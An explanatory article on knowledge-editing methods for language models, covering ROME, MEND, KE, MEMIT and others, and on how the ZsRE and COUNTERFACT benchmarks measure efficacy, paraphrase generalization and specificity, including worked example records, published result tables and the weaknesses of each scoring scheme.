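# Benchmarks for knowledge editing: ZsRE, COUNTERFACT and the difference between recalling a fact and reasoning with it

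## Knowledge editing and the questions its first tests asked

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining the model or disturbing the rest of what it has learned. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it picks up facts in the process. For example, the GPT models studied in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reliably continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The model stores such facts somewhere in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

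Changing such an entry is trivial in a database but not in a network. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) explains that each fact is spread over many weights, which also affect many other facts.

The practical reason for editing models is that they go out of date and make mistakes. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still name Theresa May rather than Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK (Johnson has since left office too). In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), a question-answering model gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia". Zhu and colleagues add private information that a model has memorised by accident, and social biases. Retraining would fix any of these problems, but it is slow and expensive. *Aging with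 GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of the LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million.

Knowledge editing also has a scientific motive, which shaped the benchmarks. Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a model stores its facts. They reasoned that if they had found the place, they should be able to write a new fact there. They present their editing method as a tool for understanding storage and don't claim that it suits large-scale practical use. A false fact serves that purpose better than a true one.

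### Facts as triples

The field writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for instance (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

Here o* is the edit target, the object that the model should give after the edit. Moving the Space Needle to Paris is written as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) → (Space Needle, located in, Paris). This edit is counterfactual, meaning that it inserts a falsehood, so if the edited model answers "Paris", the answer cannot have come from its original training.

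To test whether a model holds a triple, testers write a prompt p(s, r) that expresses the subject and relation in ordinary words, then check whether the model outputs the object. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use this test to distinguish two kinds of edit. An edit is a modification if the model already gives some object o, and an injection if it holds no such fact. For relations that allow several objects, such as "sibling", an injection adds an object and should leave the existing ones unchanged.

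### How the methods make the change

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the new fact until it gives the new answer. This teaches the new fact but damages the model's recall of other facts. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on changed facts alone, accuracy on the unchanged ones fell almost to zero. Their remedy, constrained fine-tuning, minimises the same loss but requires $\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$, where θ₀ is the original weights, θ is the edited weights and δ is the maximum distance between them. δ must be large enough for the model to learn the new fact but small enough for the constraint to have an effect. Result tables usually call the plain version FT and the constrained one FT+L or something similar.

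Hypernetwork methods train a second network to predict changes to the first network's weights. KnowledgeEditor (KE), from De Cao and colleagues, takes the question, the old answer and the desired answer as input and predicts a weight change. It is trained under a constraint that preserves the model's predictions on other inputs. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, takes the gradient, which is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights, and is trained to turn it into a more targeted change. The gradient for a d × d matrix has d² entries, but each token's contribution factors into two vectors of length d, which makes the method practical for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

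Locate-then-edit methods first pick the layers thought to store the fact. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones made the right answer likely again. Apart from an unsurprising cluster just before the output, the states that mattered were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Most of their effect came through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix in such a block as a store of pairs, each with a key vector for the subject and a value vector for what the model recalls about it. ROME computes a key for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model predict "Paris", then inserts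 the pair into the matrix with a single algebraic update.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, describe, solves for thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers (six of them in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds a safeguard. It estimates the keys of existing knowledge from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, stacks them in a matrix K₀, and multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection P chosen so that

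$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The edited matrix W returns the same values as before for all those keys. This guarantee extends to the rest of the model's knowledge only to the extent that the sampled keys represent it. Even for the sampled keys, the guarantee is approximate, because Fang and colleagues treat directions in which those keys have small components as if they had none.

Methods that add a memory module leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds a key (the internal state that the edited question produced), a learned value and a radius. If a new input falls within the radius of a key, the value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the model runs as before. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead copies one feed-forward matrix and writes the edits into the copy. A router sends a query through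 the copy only when the two matrices respond to it differently enough. Both methods were designed for lifelong editing, where corrections keep arriving for as long as the model is in use.

In-context editing changes no weights and instead states the new fact in the prompt. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025), one of several recent works to build on this method, compares two common forms. One puts a prefix before the question, such as "Imagine that the Space Needle were in Paris". The other, IKE, adds worked examples, some that repeat a new fact, some that apply it to a reworded question and some that leave an unrelated fact alone. Whether this counts as editing the model is debatable, since the change lasts only as long as the new fact stays in the prompt. Still, other methods have found it a difficult baseline to beat, along with the related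 approach of looking up the new fact in an outside store. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report that a simple lookup baseline did better than every weight-editing method they tried.

### Three questions

Two benchmarks dominated the early work. ZsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset that editing researchers repurposed, and COUNTERFACT is a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. Both mainly test the same three properties of an edited model.

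Efficacy is success on the very prompt used for the edit. Someone has moved the Space Needle to Paris with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of"; the tester enters those words again and wants to see "Paris". Over a set of edits, with f′ for the edited model,

$$\text{efficacy} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y f'(y \mid p(s,r)) = o^*\}\right]$$

which is the share of edits for which o* is now the model's most probable answer. A laxer count asks only that o* be more probable than the old object. "Paris" could then pass with a probability of 2 per cent, provided "Seattle" had dropped to 1.

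Paraphrase generalization is success on rewordings of the edit prompt. After the edit, the model should also answer "Paris" to "Which city would I have to visit to see the Space Needle?" If the edit is tied to one particular wording, the model will answer "Seattle" when the wording changes. The formula is the same as for efficacy, with the rewordings in place of the original prompt.

Specificity is the degree to which facts that should not change stay unchanged. Pike Place Market must remain in Seattle. A clumsy edit can make "Paris" the answer for every Seattle landmark, or for any question about a location, and it would still score perfectly on the first two tests. (An edit that did nothing whatever would score perfectly on this one, so none of the three numbers means much alone.)

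Specificity is also the least settled of the three, because a tester has to decide which facts to probe. Mitchell and colleagues drew unrelated inputs at random, giving "What sports team does Messi play for?" as an example. The MEMIT paper suggests testing close neighbours, such as asking what Kobe Bryant plays after an edit that moves Michael Jordan from basketball to baseball. The tests also differ in what they count as "unchanged". Mitchell and colleagues compare the model's output before and after the edit, whereas the ROME paper's test on ZsRE checks whether the edited model gives the true answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer about Pike Place Market before and after the edit therefore passes Mitchell and colleagues' test but fails the ROME paper's.

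The names vary from paper to paper, and they do not always vary harmlessly.

| Paper | Efficacy | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues (KE) | success rate | equivalence accuracy | retain accuracy |
| Mitchell and colleagues (MEND) | reliability | generality | locality |
| Meng and colleagues (ROME) | efficacy | generalization, paraphrase score | specificity, neighborhood score |
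| Wang and colleagues (WISE) | reliability | generalization | locality |

"Edit success" is often another name for efficacy, but the MEND paper averages it over the edit prompt and its rewordings. The KE paper defines "reliability" as updating a fact without affecting the others, so the term also covers specificity. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends "generality" to any question whose answer depends logically on the edited fact, which is a much harder test than a rewording. Ren and colleagues treat that as a separate, fourth criterion called portability.

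### Getting the answer out of the model

Many answers are longer than one token, so the score depends on how the tester extracts them. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and checks, at each position, whether the model would have predicted the correct token from the question and the correct tokens before it. Suppose an edit corrects an answer from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, and each first name and surname is one token. If the edited model still predicts "Theresa" first, it gets that token wrong. But at the next position the tester has already supplied "Boris", and predicting "Johnson" after "Boris" is easy even without the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the procedure is quick because one pass through the model covers the whole answer.

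In free generation, which most papers call autoregressive decoding, the model receives only the question. It writes one token at a time, adding each to its input, until it stops by itself. An early mistake therefore carries into the rest of the answer, and the model also has to stop at the right point. People use deployed models this way, so *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) argues that teacher forcing should be used in training but not in testing. Some later work agrees, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which makes free generation a core measure.

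A model that generates text freely can write out a chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) define in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They prompted models to do this by including a few worked examples. Asked which country the Space Needle is in, an edited model might write that the Space Needle is in Paris, that Paris is in France, and that the answer is France. After the first step, the edited fact is in the text, and the model can read it when writing the next steps. A model that has to answer immediately can't do this, so the same edit can look much better with written steps than without them.

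The question about the country differs in kind from the first three. A model could put the Space Needle in Paris however the question is worded, leave Pike Place Market where it was, and score perfectly on efficacy, paraphrase generalization and specificity. It may still tell a visitor to bring US dollars for the ticket. Cohen and colleagues call completing the edited fact, reworded or not, the most basic "sanity-check", and want tests to cover the facts that follow from it too. A model that gives the new answer when asked for it may only be recalling it by rote, and the three original questions do not distinguish this from being able to use the new fact to answer something else.

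## ZsRE: does the edited model reproduce the new answer?

ZsRE was originally built for relation extraction, the task of pulling triples out of text to fill a database. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and turned every relation into a question. To complete the triple (Turing, educated at, ?), a program reads "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" and answers "Which university did Turing graduate from?" "Zero-shot" refers to relations that were not in the program's training data. Extracting a new relation only requires writing a question for it.

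Crowd workers wrote questions for whole relations rather than single facts, which kept the cost of the crowd work to about $1,250. A worker saw four sentences with the subject replaced by X and the answer underlined, then wrote a question about X that the underlined words answered in each sentence. Other workers tested the questions on new sentences. This left 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, such as "What did x do for a living?" and "What is x's job?" for occupation. Filling the templates with names produced over 30 million examples, each with a question, a Wikipedia sentence and the answers in that sentence.

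De Cao and colleagues turned ZsRE into an editing test by removing the sentence that came with each question. The model then has to answer from its weights, the part that an editor changes. They chose ZsRE over better-known question sets such as SQuAD because it already had human rewordings of the same question. They also dropped the zero-shot part and re-split the data so that the same relations occur in training and testing. Then they trained BART, a model with 139 million parameters, to answer the questions, and it got 22.1 per cent right.

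Only about 30 per cent of the data had human paraphrases, so De Cao and colleagues made more by machine-translating the questions into German and back. They kept a paraphrase only if the unedited BART gave it the same answer as the original question. This removes bad translations, but it probably also removes some good paraphrases that BART answered differently, and an edit seems most likely to fail on those. Some bad translations may still have got through. Their editor, KE, scored 92.1 per cent on the human paraphrases and 86.5 per cent on the machine-made ones, which they suspect are sometimes not equivalent or not fluent.

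The edit targets also came from BART. De Cao and colleagues listed its most probable answers to each question using beam search, which tracks several candidate answers as the model generates text. They used all of these answers except the top one because they wanted plausible targets. If the edit concerns a head of state, for example, the new answer should be a person and not an arbitrary string.

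Mitchell and colleagues reused the questions, paraphrases and method of choosing targets. They added a randomly drawn question about something else to each record to test specificity.

### One record, scored by hand

Mitchell and colleagues give this record as an example:

| Use | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Which continent is Mount Andrews on? | South America |
| Paraphrase | In which continent is Mount Andrews located? | South America |
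| Unrelated question | To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in? | EastEnders |

The editor receives only the first row, and the tester then asks the edited model all three questions. The score doesn't depend on whether Mount Andrews is really in South America. Another example changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa.

Meng and colleagues score all three questions with the efficacy formula, which gives 1 if the expected answer is the model's most probable one and 0 otherwise. For the unrelated question, the correct answer, EastEnders, replaces o*.

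Suppose the edited model answers "South America", "North America" and "Coronation Street". It scores 1 for efficacy, 0 for the paraphrase and 0 for specificity. The specificity score may be 0 only because the model already got that question wrong before the edit.

The formula does not specify how to score answers of several tokens. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reports that, in practice, testers score each token of a ZsRE answer and average the results, so a model that gets three of four tokens right scores 0.75. Under teacher forcing, the model above could get "North" wrong and "America" right, and score 0.5 for a paraphrase answer that any reader would mark wrong.

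### The results on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on 10,000 ZsRE records with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. KE and MEND each appear twice in the results because both depend on a trained network. The ordinary versions learned to edit from Wikipedia passages, so Meng and colleagues also trained versions on ZsRE to make the comparison fair.

| Editor | Efficacy | Specificity |
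|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 23.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3 | 23.4 |
| KE | 65.5 | 24.9 |
| KE, trained on ZsRE | 92.4 | 23.8 |
| MEND | 75.9 | 24.1 |
| MEND, trained on ZsRE | 99.4 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 24.2 |

The best editors have nearly the same efficacy. Plain fine-tuning, the crudest method in the table, comes within 0.2 points of ROME's 99.8. Meng and colleagues play down ROME's score, remarking that it is not hard to insert a fact that the model can regurgitate. Scores were already near the ceiling on smaller models. When Mitchell and colleagues edited BART, fine-tuning had a success rate of 0.96 over edit questions and paraphrases together, against 0.98 for both KE and MEND.

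The paraphrase scores in the GPT-2 XL experiment are more informative. The unedited model scores 21.3. Constrained fine-tuning reaches only 47.2, despite an efficacy of 92.3, so in many cases it taught the model to give the new answer to only one wording of the question. Training on ZsRE raises MEND from 65.3 to 99.3 and KE from 61.4 to 90.0. ROME, which needs no such training, does well on paraphrases but scores below the ZsRE-trained versions of MEND and KE. The highest scores therefore partly reflect practice on the same kind of question.

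### Why the specificity score hardly moves

Specificity stays between 23.2 and 24.9 for every editor, against 24.2 for the unedited model, with a margin of error of 0.5 on each figure. KE scores slightly higher than the unedited model. Meng and colleagues call the score an insensitive measure of damage. The unrelated questions are drawn from a very wide range of facts, whereas an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. For example, an edit that made the model place every mountain in South America would not change its answer about which show Dennis Rickman appears in.

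Mitchell and colleagues observed such spillover when they used MEND to edit a T5 model to answer that Opel makes the Astra. The edited model still named the correct makers of the Mustang and the Wrangler, but it also attributed the Volkswagen Golf and the Ford F-150 to Opel. In another case, they corrected the model's answer for who recorded "Thriller" to Michael Jackson, and it then attributed AC/DC's "Back in Black" to him too. A question drawn at random would seldom be about a car or a record, so the specificity score would rarely reflect either mistake.

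The low starting accuracy also hides damage. GPT-2 XL gets about three quarters of the unrelated questions wrong before any edit, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not change its accuracy. The earlier experiment by De Cao and colleagues gives an idea of how much damage can be missed, because they measured both accuracy and the share of answers that stayed the same. After they fine-tuned all of BART's layers on an edit, it kept only 67.6 per cent of its previous answers to other questions, but its accuracy fell by 4.5 per cent of its original value. With a version of their own editor that limited only the size of the weight change, BART kept 46.7 per cent of its answers and its accuracy fell by 9.2 per cent.

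So the fault lies partly in the scoring, not only in the questions. ZsRE questions can reveal damage if the tester asks enough of them and compares the answers with the model's own earlier ones. Meng and colleagues lost most of that information by asking one random question per edit and checking the answer against the truth. Some of the seven editors may have done no harm, but we can't tell which from these numbers. For COUNTERFACT, Meng and colleagues instead chose subjects similar to the edited one.

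### Were the edits too easy?

Meng and colleagues also cite an objection from Hase and colleagues (2021) that the standard benchmarks underestimate how hard editing is, because they often test only targets to which the model already assigned a high probability. Moving an answer from second place to first should take a much smaller change than making the model give an answer to which it had assigned almost no probability. An editing method could therefore score highly without being able to insert a surprising fact.

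The edit targets for BART are always chosen from its next-best guesses, never its top answer. Its efficacy before editing is therefore zero, but that doesn't guarantee that the edits are hard.

GPT-2 XL did not supply the edit targets, but it apparently predicts them about as well as it predicts true answers. An editor that did nothing would have an efficacy of 22.2, as the first row shows. If the targets were surprising falsehoods, one would expect a figure near zero. The figure is also close to 24.2, the model's accuracy on the unrelated questions, where the expected answers are true. Some of the targets may be true, since Mitchell and colleagues count the correct answer among the plausible targets for a question.

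The 22.2 doesn't show that the model already knew a fifth of the answers, because some of it may be partial credit for easy tokens. Pohl and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-2 XL scores 0.239 on ZsRE token by token but only 0.049 when it has to write the answer itself. On the other hand, the score counts only the model's top prediction, so it misses targets ranked second or third, the case that worried Hase and colleagues. Measuring how easy the edits were would require the probability of each target before the edit. COUNTERFACT deals with this problem by using false targets that start out less likely than the truth.

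Likely targets still have some merit. Somebody who updates a prime minister will usually want to insert a politician who appeared in the model's training data, and that is an easy edit in this sense. Mitchell and colleagues also tested MEND on real mistakes, with the correct answers as targets. It worked reliably, so they conclude that BART's suggestions are reasonable stand-ins for real corrections. This seems a fair defence of ZsRE as a test of routine updates. It is much less convincing as a defence of its use by Meng and colleagues, who wanted to show that they could write an arbitrary fact into a location they had found in the model.

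### What a high score establishes

A high ZsRE score means the edited model gives the new answer to a short question about the subject and relation, in the original wording or a close variant. A low score is also informative, because some methods fail even this test. When Mitchell and colleagues moved from BART to a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, KE's success rate dropped from 0.98 to 0.04, while MEND's was still 0.89. When they made 125 edits to BART at once, 67 per cent succeeded with MEND, compared with 11 per cent with ENN, an older method that trains the model in advance to be easy to edit.

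A model can score high even when very little in it has changed. In the same paper, Mitchell and colleagues built a simple editor that only stores information about each edit. It saves the target and the average of the model's final-layer states for the edit question. If a new question's average state is within a set distance of the saved one, the editor outputs the saved target. Otherwise the model answers as usual. On ZsRE with BART, this cache had a success rate above 0.99, slightly better than MEND's 0.98, and both lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by 0.002.

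The cache scores nearly full marks on ZsRE by rote recall. It recognises a similar question and repeats a stored string, but cannot apply the new fact to anything. It does need careful tuning. Doubling the distance lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points, and halving it reduced the success rate to 0.70. When the edits concerned the continuation of Wikipedia passages, which are typically ten times as long as a ZsRE question, the cache's success rate was 0.001, against 0.86 for MEND. Mitchell and colleagues attribute its success on ZsRE to the questions, which are mostly short and contain one subject, one relation and one object.

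Researchers were still reporting ZsRE results in 2025, and Pohl and colleagues name it and COUNTERFACT as the field's two main datasets for the three original questions. In their token-by-token test, they made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J with four quite different editors. MEMIT scored 0.727, a light form of fine-tuning scored 0.756, and putting the new facts in the prompt scored 0.764. The differences were larger on GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT scored 0.495 and the prompt 0.724. They also ran COUNTERFACT and two newer benchmarks whose questions require the model to infer something from the edited fact. ZsRE records contain no such questions.

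## COUNTERFACT: does an unlikely edit take hold without spreading to similar subjects?

Meng and colleagues built COUNTERFACT to test whether a ROME edit works when the model assigns the new fact a low probability, and whether the edit spreads to similar subjects. ZsRE left both points open, and its random questions hardly test the second. The researchers also hoped to distinguish a change in a stored fact from a change in only the word the model produces after a particular prompt.

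### How a record is put together

COUNTERFACT is built from PARAREL, a collection of facts that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. Its subjects, relations and objects all have entries in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each relation has several hand-written templates, such as "{} plays the sport of", in which a tester fills the gap with a name.

A record starts from one true triple (s, r, o). Meng and colleagues draw the edit target o* from the objects that PARAREL lists for the same relation, so a city, for example, is replaced by another city. One template supplies the edit prompt and two others the paraphrase prompts. To test specificity, they query Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and original object, then sample ten prompts about them. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, these neighbourhood prompts might concern the Louvre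 or the Champs-Élysées. They reason that the model represents such subjects similarly, so an edit to one is more likely to affect the others.

The finished dataset has 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects, with about 645 records per relation. Case 1067 moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

| Use | Prompt | Object that should be more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
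| Paraphrase | The headquarter of Gazi University is located in | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Neighbourhood | The headquarter of TRT Haber is located in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | Agricultural Bank is headquartered in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | TRT Avaz is based in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | AnadoluJet's headquarters are in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | The headquarters of National Intelligence Organization is in | Ankara |
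| Neighbourhood | The headquarter of MKE Ankaragücü is in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | The headquarters of Agricultural Bank is in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | Gençlerbirliği S.K. is headquartered in | Ankara |
| Generation | Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by | (free text) |
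| Generation | The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including | (free text) |
| Generation | One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating | (free text) |

Meng and colleagues wrote the generation prompts by hand for each relation. The prompts steer the model towards a topic where the fact matters without asking for it. The record repeats them to sample several continuations, since the model's choice of words is partly random. For comparison, each record also includes Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new object, in this case organisations based in Glasgow.

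The neighbours in this record are not very close to Gazi University. They include a bank, an airline, two television channels and two football clubs, one with "Ankara" in its name, but no other university.

The released data also contain features that this record lacks. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) includes a record that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. Each of its paraphrase prompts comes after an irrelevant sentence, such as "An album was recorded for Capitol Nashville but never released." The edit therefore has to hold when both the context and the wording change. The record also has "attribute prompts" about people whose mother tongue is already English, such as Douglas Adams.

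### The scores

The three main scores compare two probabilities, that of the edit target o* and that of the old object o. Let P be the edited model's probability for an object after a given prompt. The efficacy score (ES) and efficacy magnitude (EM) are

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{P(o^*) > P(o)\}\big], \qquad \text{EM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(o^*) - P(o)\big]$$

ES is the share of records in which the new object beats the old one on the edit prompt, and EM is the average margin. The paraphrase score (PS) and magnitude (PM) apply the same formulas to the paraphrase prompts. The neighbourhood score (NS) and magnitude (NM) reverse the comparison, because there the old object is still correct:

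$$\text{NS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{P(o) > P(o^*)\}\big], \qquad \text{NM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(o) - P(o^*)\big]$$

Suppose an edited model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara on the edit prompt and on one of the two paraphrases, but still gives Ankara the higher probability on seven of the ten neighbourhood prompts. On this record it scores 100 for efficacy, 50 for paraphrases and 70 for the neighbourhood.

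The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three success rates:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{ES}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{PS}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{NS}}}$$

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the rates are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4:

$$S = \frac{3}{0.01000 + 0.01037 + 0.01326} = 89.2$$

For plain fine-tuning, they are 100.0, 87.9 and 40.4:

$$S = \frac{3}{0.01000 + 0.01138 + 0.02475} = 65.0$$

The published figure for fine-tuning is 65.1, presumably because of rounding. An ordinary average would be 76.1. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the weakest of the three rates, so perfect efficacy can't make up for heavy spillover.

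The generation prompts are used for two further scores, which are not part of S. Consistency measures how much the model's text resembles the Wikipedia articles about subjects with the new object. It is the cosine similarity between two lists of word weights (TF-IDF), one for each text. A word has more weight if it is frequent in that text and rare in others, so "Glasgow" counts for much more than "the". Word order does not affect the score, so a text can score well just by using the right vocabulary.

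Fluency is the entropy of the word pairs and triples in the text, $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$, where f(k) is the fraction of pairs (or triples) equal to k. A text with eight different pairs, each occurring once, scores 3 bits, while a text with one pair repeated eight times scores 0. The score drops when a damaged model repeats itself, as one fine-tuned GPT-J did when it continued a sentence about a musician's parents with "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt". The published figures are in the hundreds and seem to be bits multiplied by 100.

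### How the editors compared

Meng and colleagues tested eight editors on GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 records. Besides the editors from the ZsRE test, they included Knowledge Neurons, a method by Dai and colleagues that finds individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights. They also trained new versions of KE and MEND on COUNTERFACT.

| Editor | ES | PS | NS | S | Fluency | Consistency |
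|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| KE, trained on COUNTERFACT | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 383.0 | 24.5 |
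| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND, trained on COUNTERFACT | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 570.0 | 33.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

Efficacy again barely separates the editors, since six of the eight score above 99. The neighbourhood score ranges from 5.5 to 75.4, whereas specificity on ZsRE differed by less than two points between editors. Training on the benchmark helped KE and MEND on ZsRE but hurt them here. It raised MEND's paraphrase score from 65.4 to 97.0 but cut its neighbourhood score from 37.9 to 5.5. When the trained MEND changes the university's location from Ankara to Glasgow, it apparently does the same to nearly everything else in Ankara. Its S is half that of the unedited model.

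ROME is the only editor in the table that does well on both paraphrases and neighbours. Its neighbourhood score is only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. On 2,000 records with GPT-J, ROME's S was 91.5, and constrained fine-tuning came second with 68.7. Plain fine-tuning had an efficacy of 100.0 on GPT-J but a neighbourhood score of only 10.3. ROME's inventors also designed the benchmark, so some caution is warranted, but they gave the fine-tuning baselines a fair chance by testing different layers on 50 records and choosing the best.

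The first row also shows that the edits are not always unlikely. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one in 22.2 per cent of records. On average, the true object's probability is only 4.8 percentage points higher. The false object is less likely in most records, as Meng and colleagues intended, but the model had learned many of the "old facts" only weakly or not at all.

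### What the edited models wrote

The generated text gives some idea of effects that the scores don't measure. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The model with constrained fine-tuning still credited him with discovering radium. With MEND, the model also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond". The edit had not mentioned the lake, so the model had connected the new location with information it already had.

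This is more than rote recall, but it is a single example that Meng and colleagues selected. Consistency is the only automatic score that could detect such connections, and it counts shared words. The scores also don't detect what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where an edit changes what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. After constrained fine-tuning, the model described Liberty Island as a university campus. After a ROME edit attributed the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

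Meng and colleagues also asked 15 unpaid volunteers to rank passages by three models: GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the same model edited with constrained fine-tuning, and the original. The passages covered 50 false facts, and the volunteers made 150 rankings for consistency with the new fact and 150 for fluency. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME as the more consistent of the two edited models. One of the false facts was that the ice hockey player Marián Hossa plays baseball. All three raters preferred ROME's passage about him, in which Hossa regrets not having a good fastball.

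The volunteers were 1.3 times less likely to rate ROME as more fluent than constrained fine-tuning. The entropy scores did not show this disadvantage, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. COUNTERFACT can't reveal this limit because its prompts all run from subject to object. Meng and colleagues also did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they warn that even a successfully edited model will generate plausible new claims that have no basis. COUNTERFACT suits ROME's original purpose as a research tool, but it became a general benchmark. For example, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing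 Factual Associations in Mamba*, used its first 2,000 records and the same score S to show that ROME also works on Mamba, a language model without the transformer's feed-forward blocks.

### When 2 per cent beats 1 per cent

If the edited model gives Glasgow a probability of 2 per cent, Ankara 1 per cent and Istanbul 60 per cent, the edit counts as a success because Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, although the model will most likely say Istanbul. The neighbourhood score can miss damage to similar subjects for the same reason. If an edit lowers Ankara from 60 to 2 per cent for the Turkish Red Crescent and leaves Glasgow at 1, the score records no damage because Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow.

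COUNTERFACT compares two candidate answers because many PARAREL templates are open-ended. The natural next word after "Danielle Darrieux, a native" is "of", whatever language she spoke, so a test that required "English" or "French" as the top prediction would fail models that have stored the fact. The comparison avoids this problem but ignores everything else the model might output.

EM averages P(o*) − P(o), and P(o) can't be negative, so the average probability of the edit target is at least as high as EM. ROME's EM on GPT-2 XL is 97.9 points, so the edited model gives the new object an average probability of at least 97.9 per cent, and ROME's efficacy can't consist of narrow wins like Glasgow's. On paraphrases, the lower bound is 62.7 per cent for ROME but only 12.2 for MEND and 14.6 for KE, although MEND and KE pass 65.4 and 75.4 per cent of the paraphrase tests. Many of their successes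 could be as narrow as 2 against 1.

The bound is weakest for the neighbours. NM is 5.0 points for the unedited GPT-2 XL and 4.2 after ROME, and margins this small guarantee almost nothing about what the model would generate. Figures in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* suggest that a model can often pass the comparison without producing the right answer. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL passes on 77.8 per cent of neighbourhood prompts but gives the exact expected answer on only 10.5 per cent. The second figure is too low, since exact matching also rejects correct answers in other words, but the gap is large.

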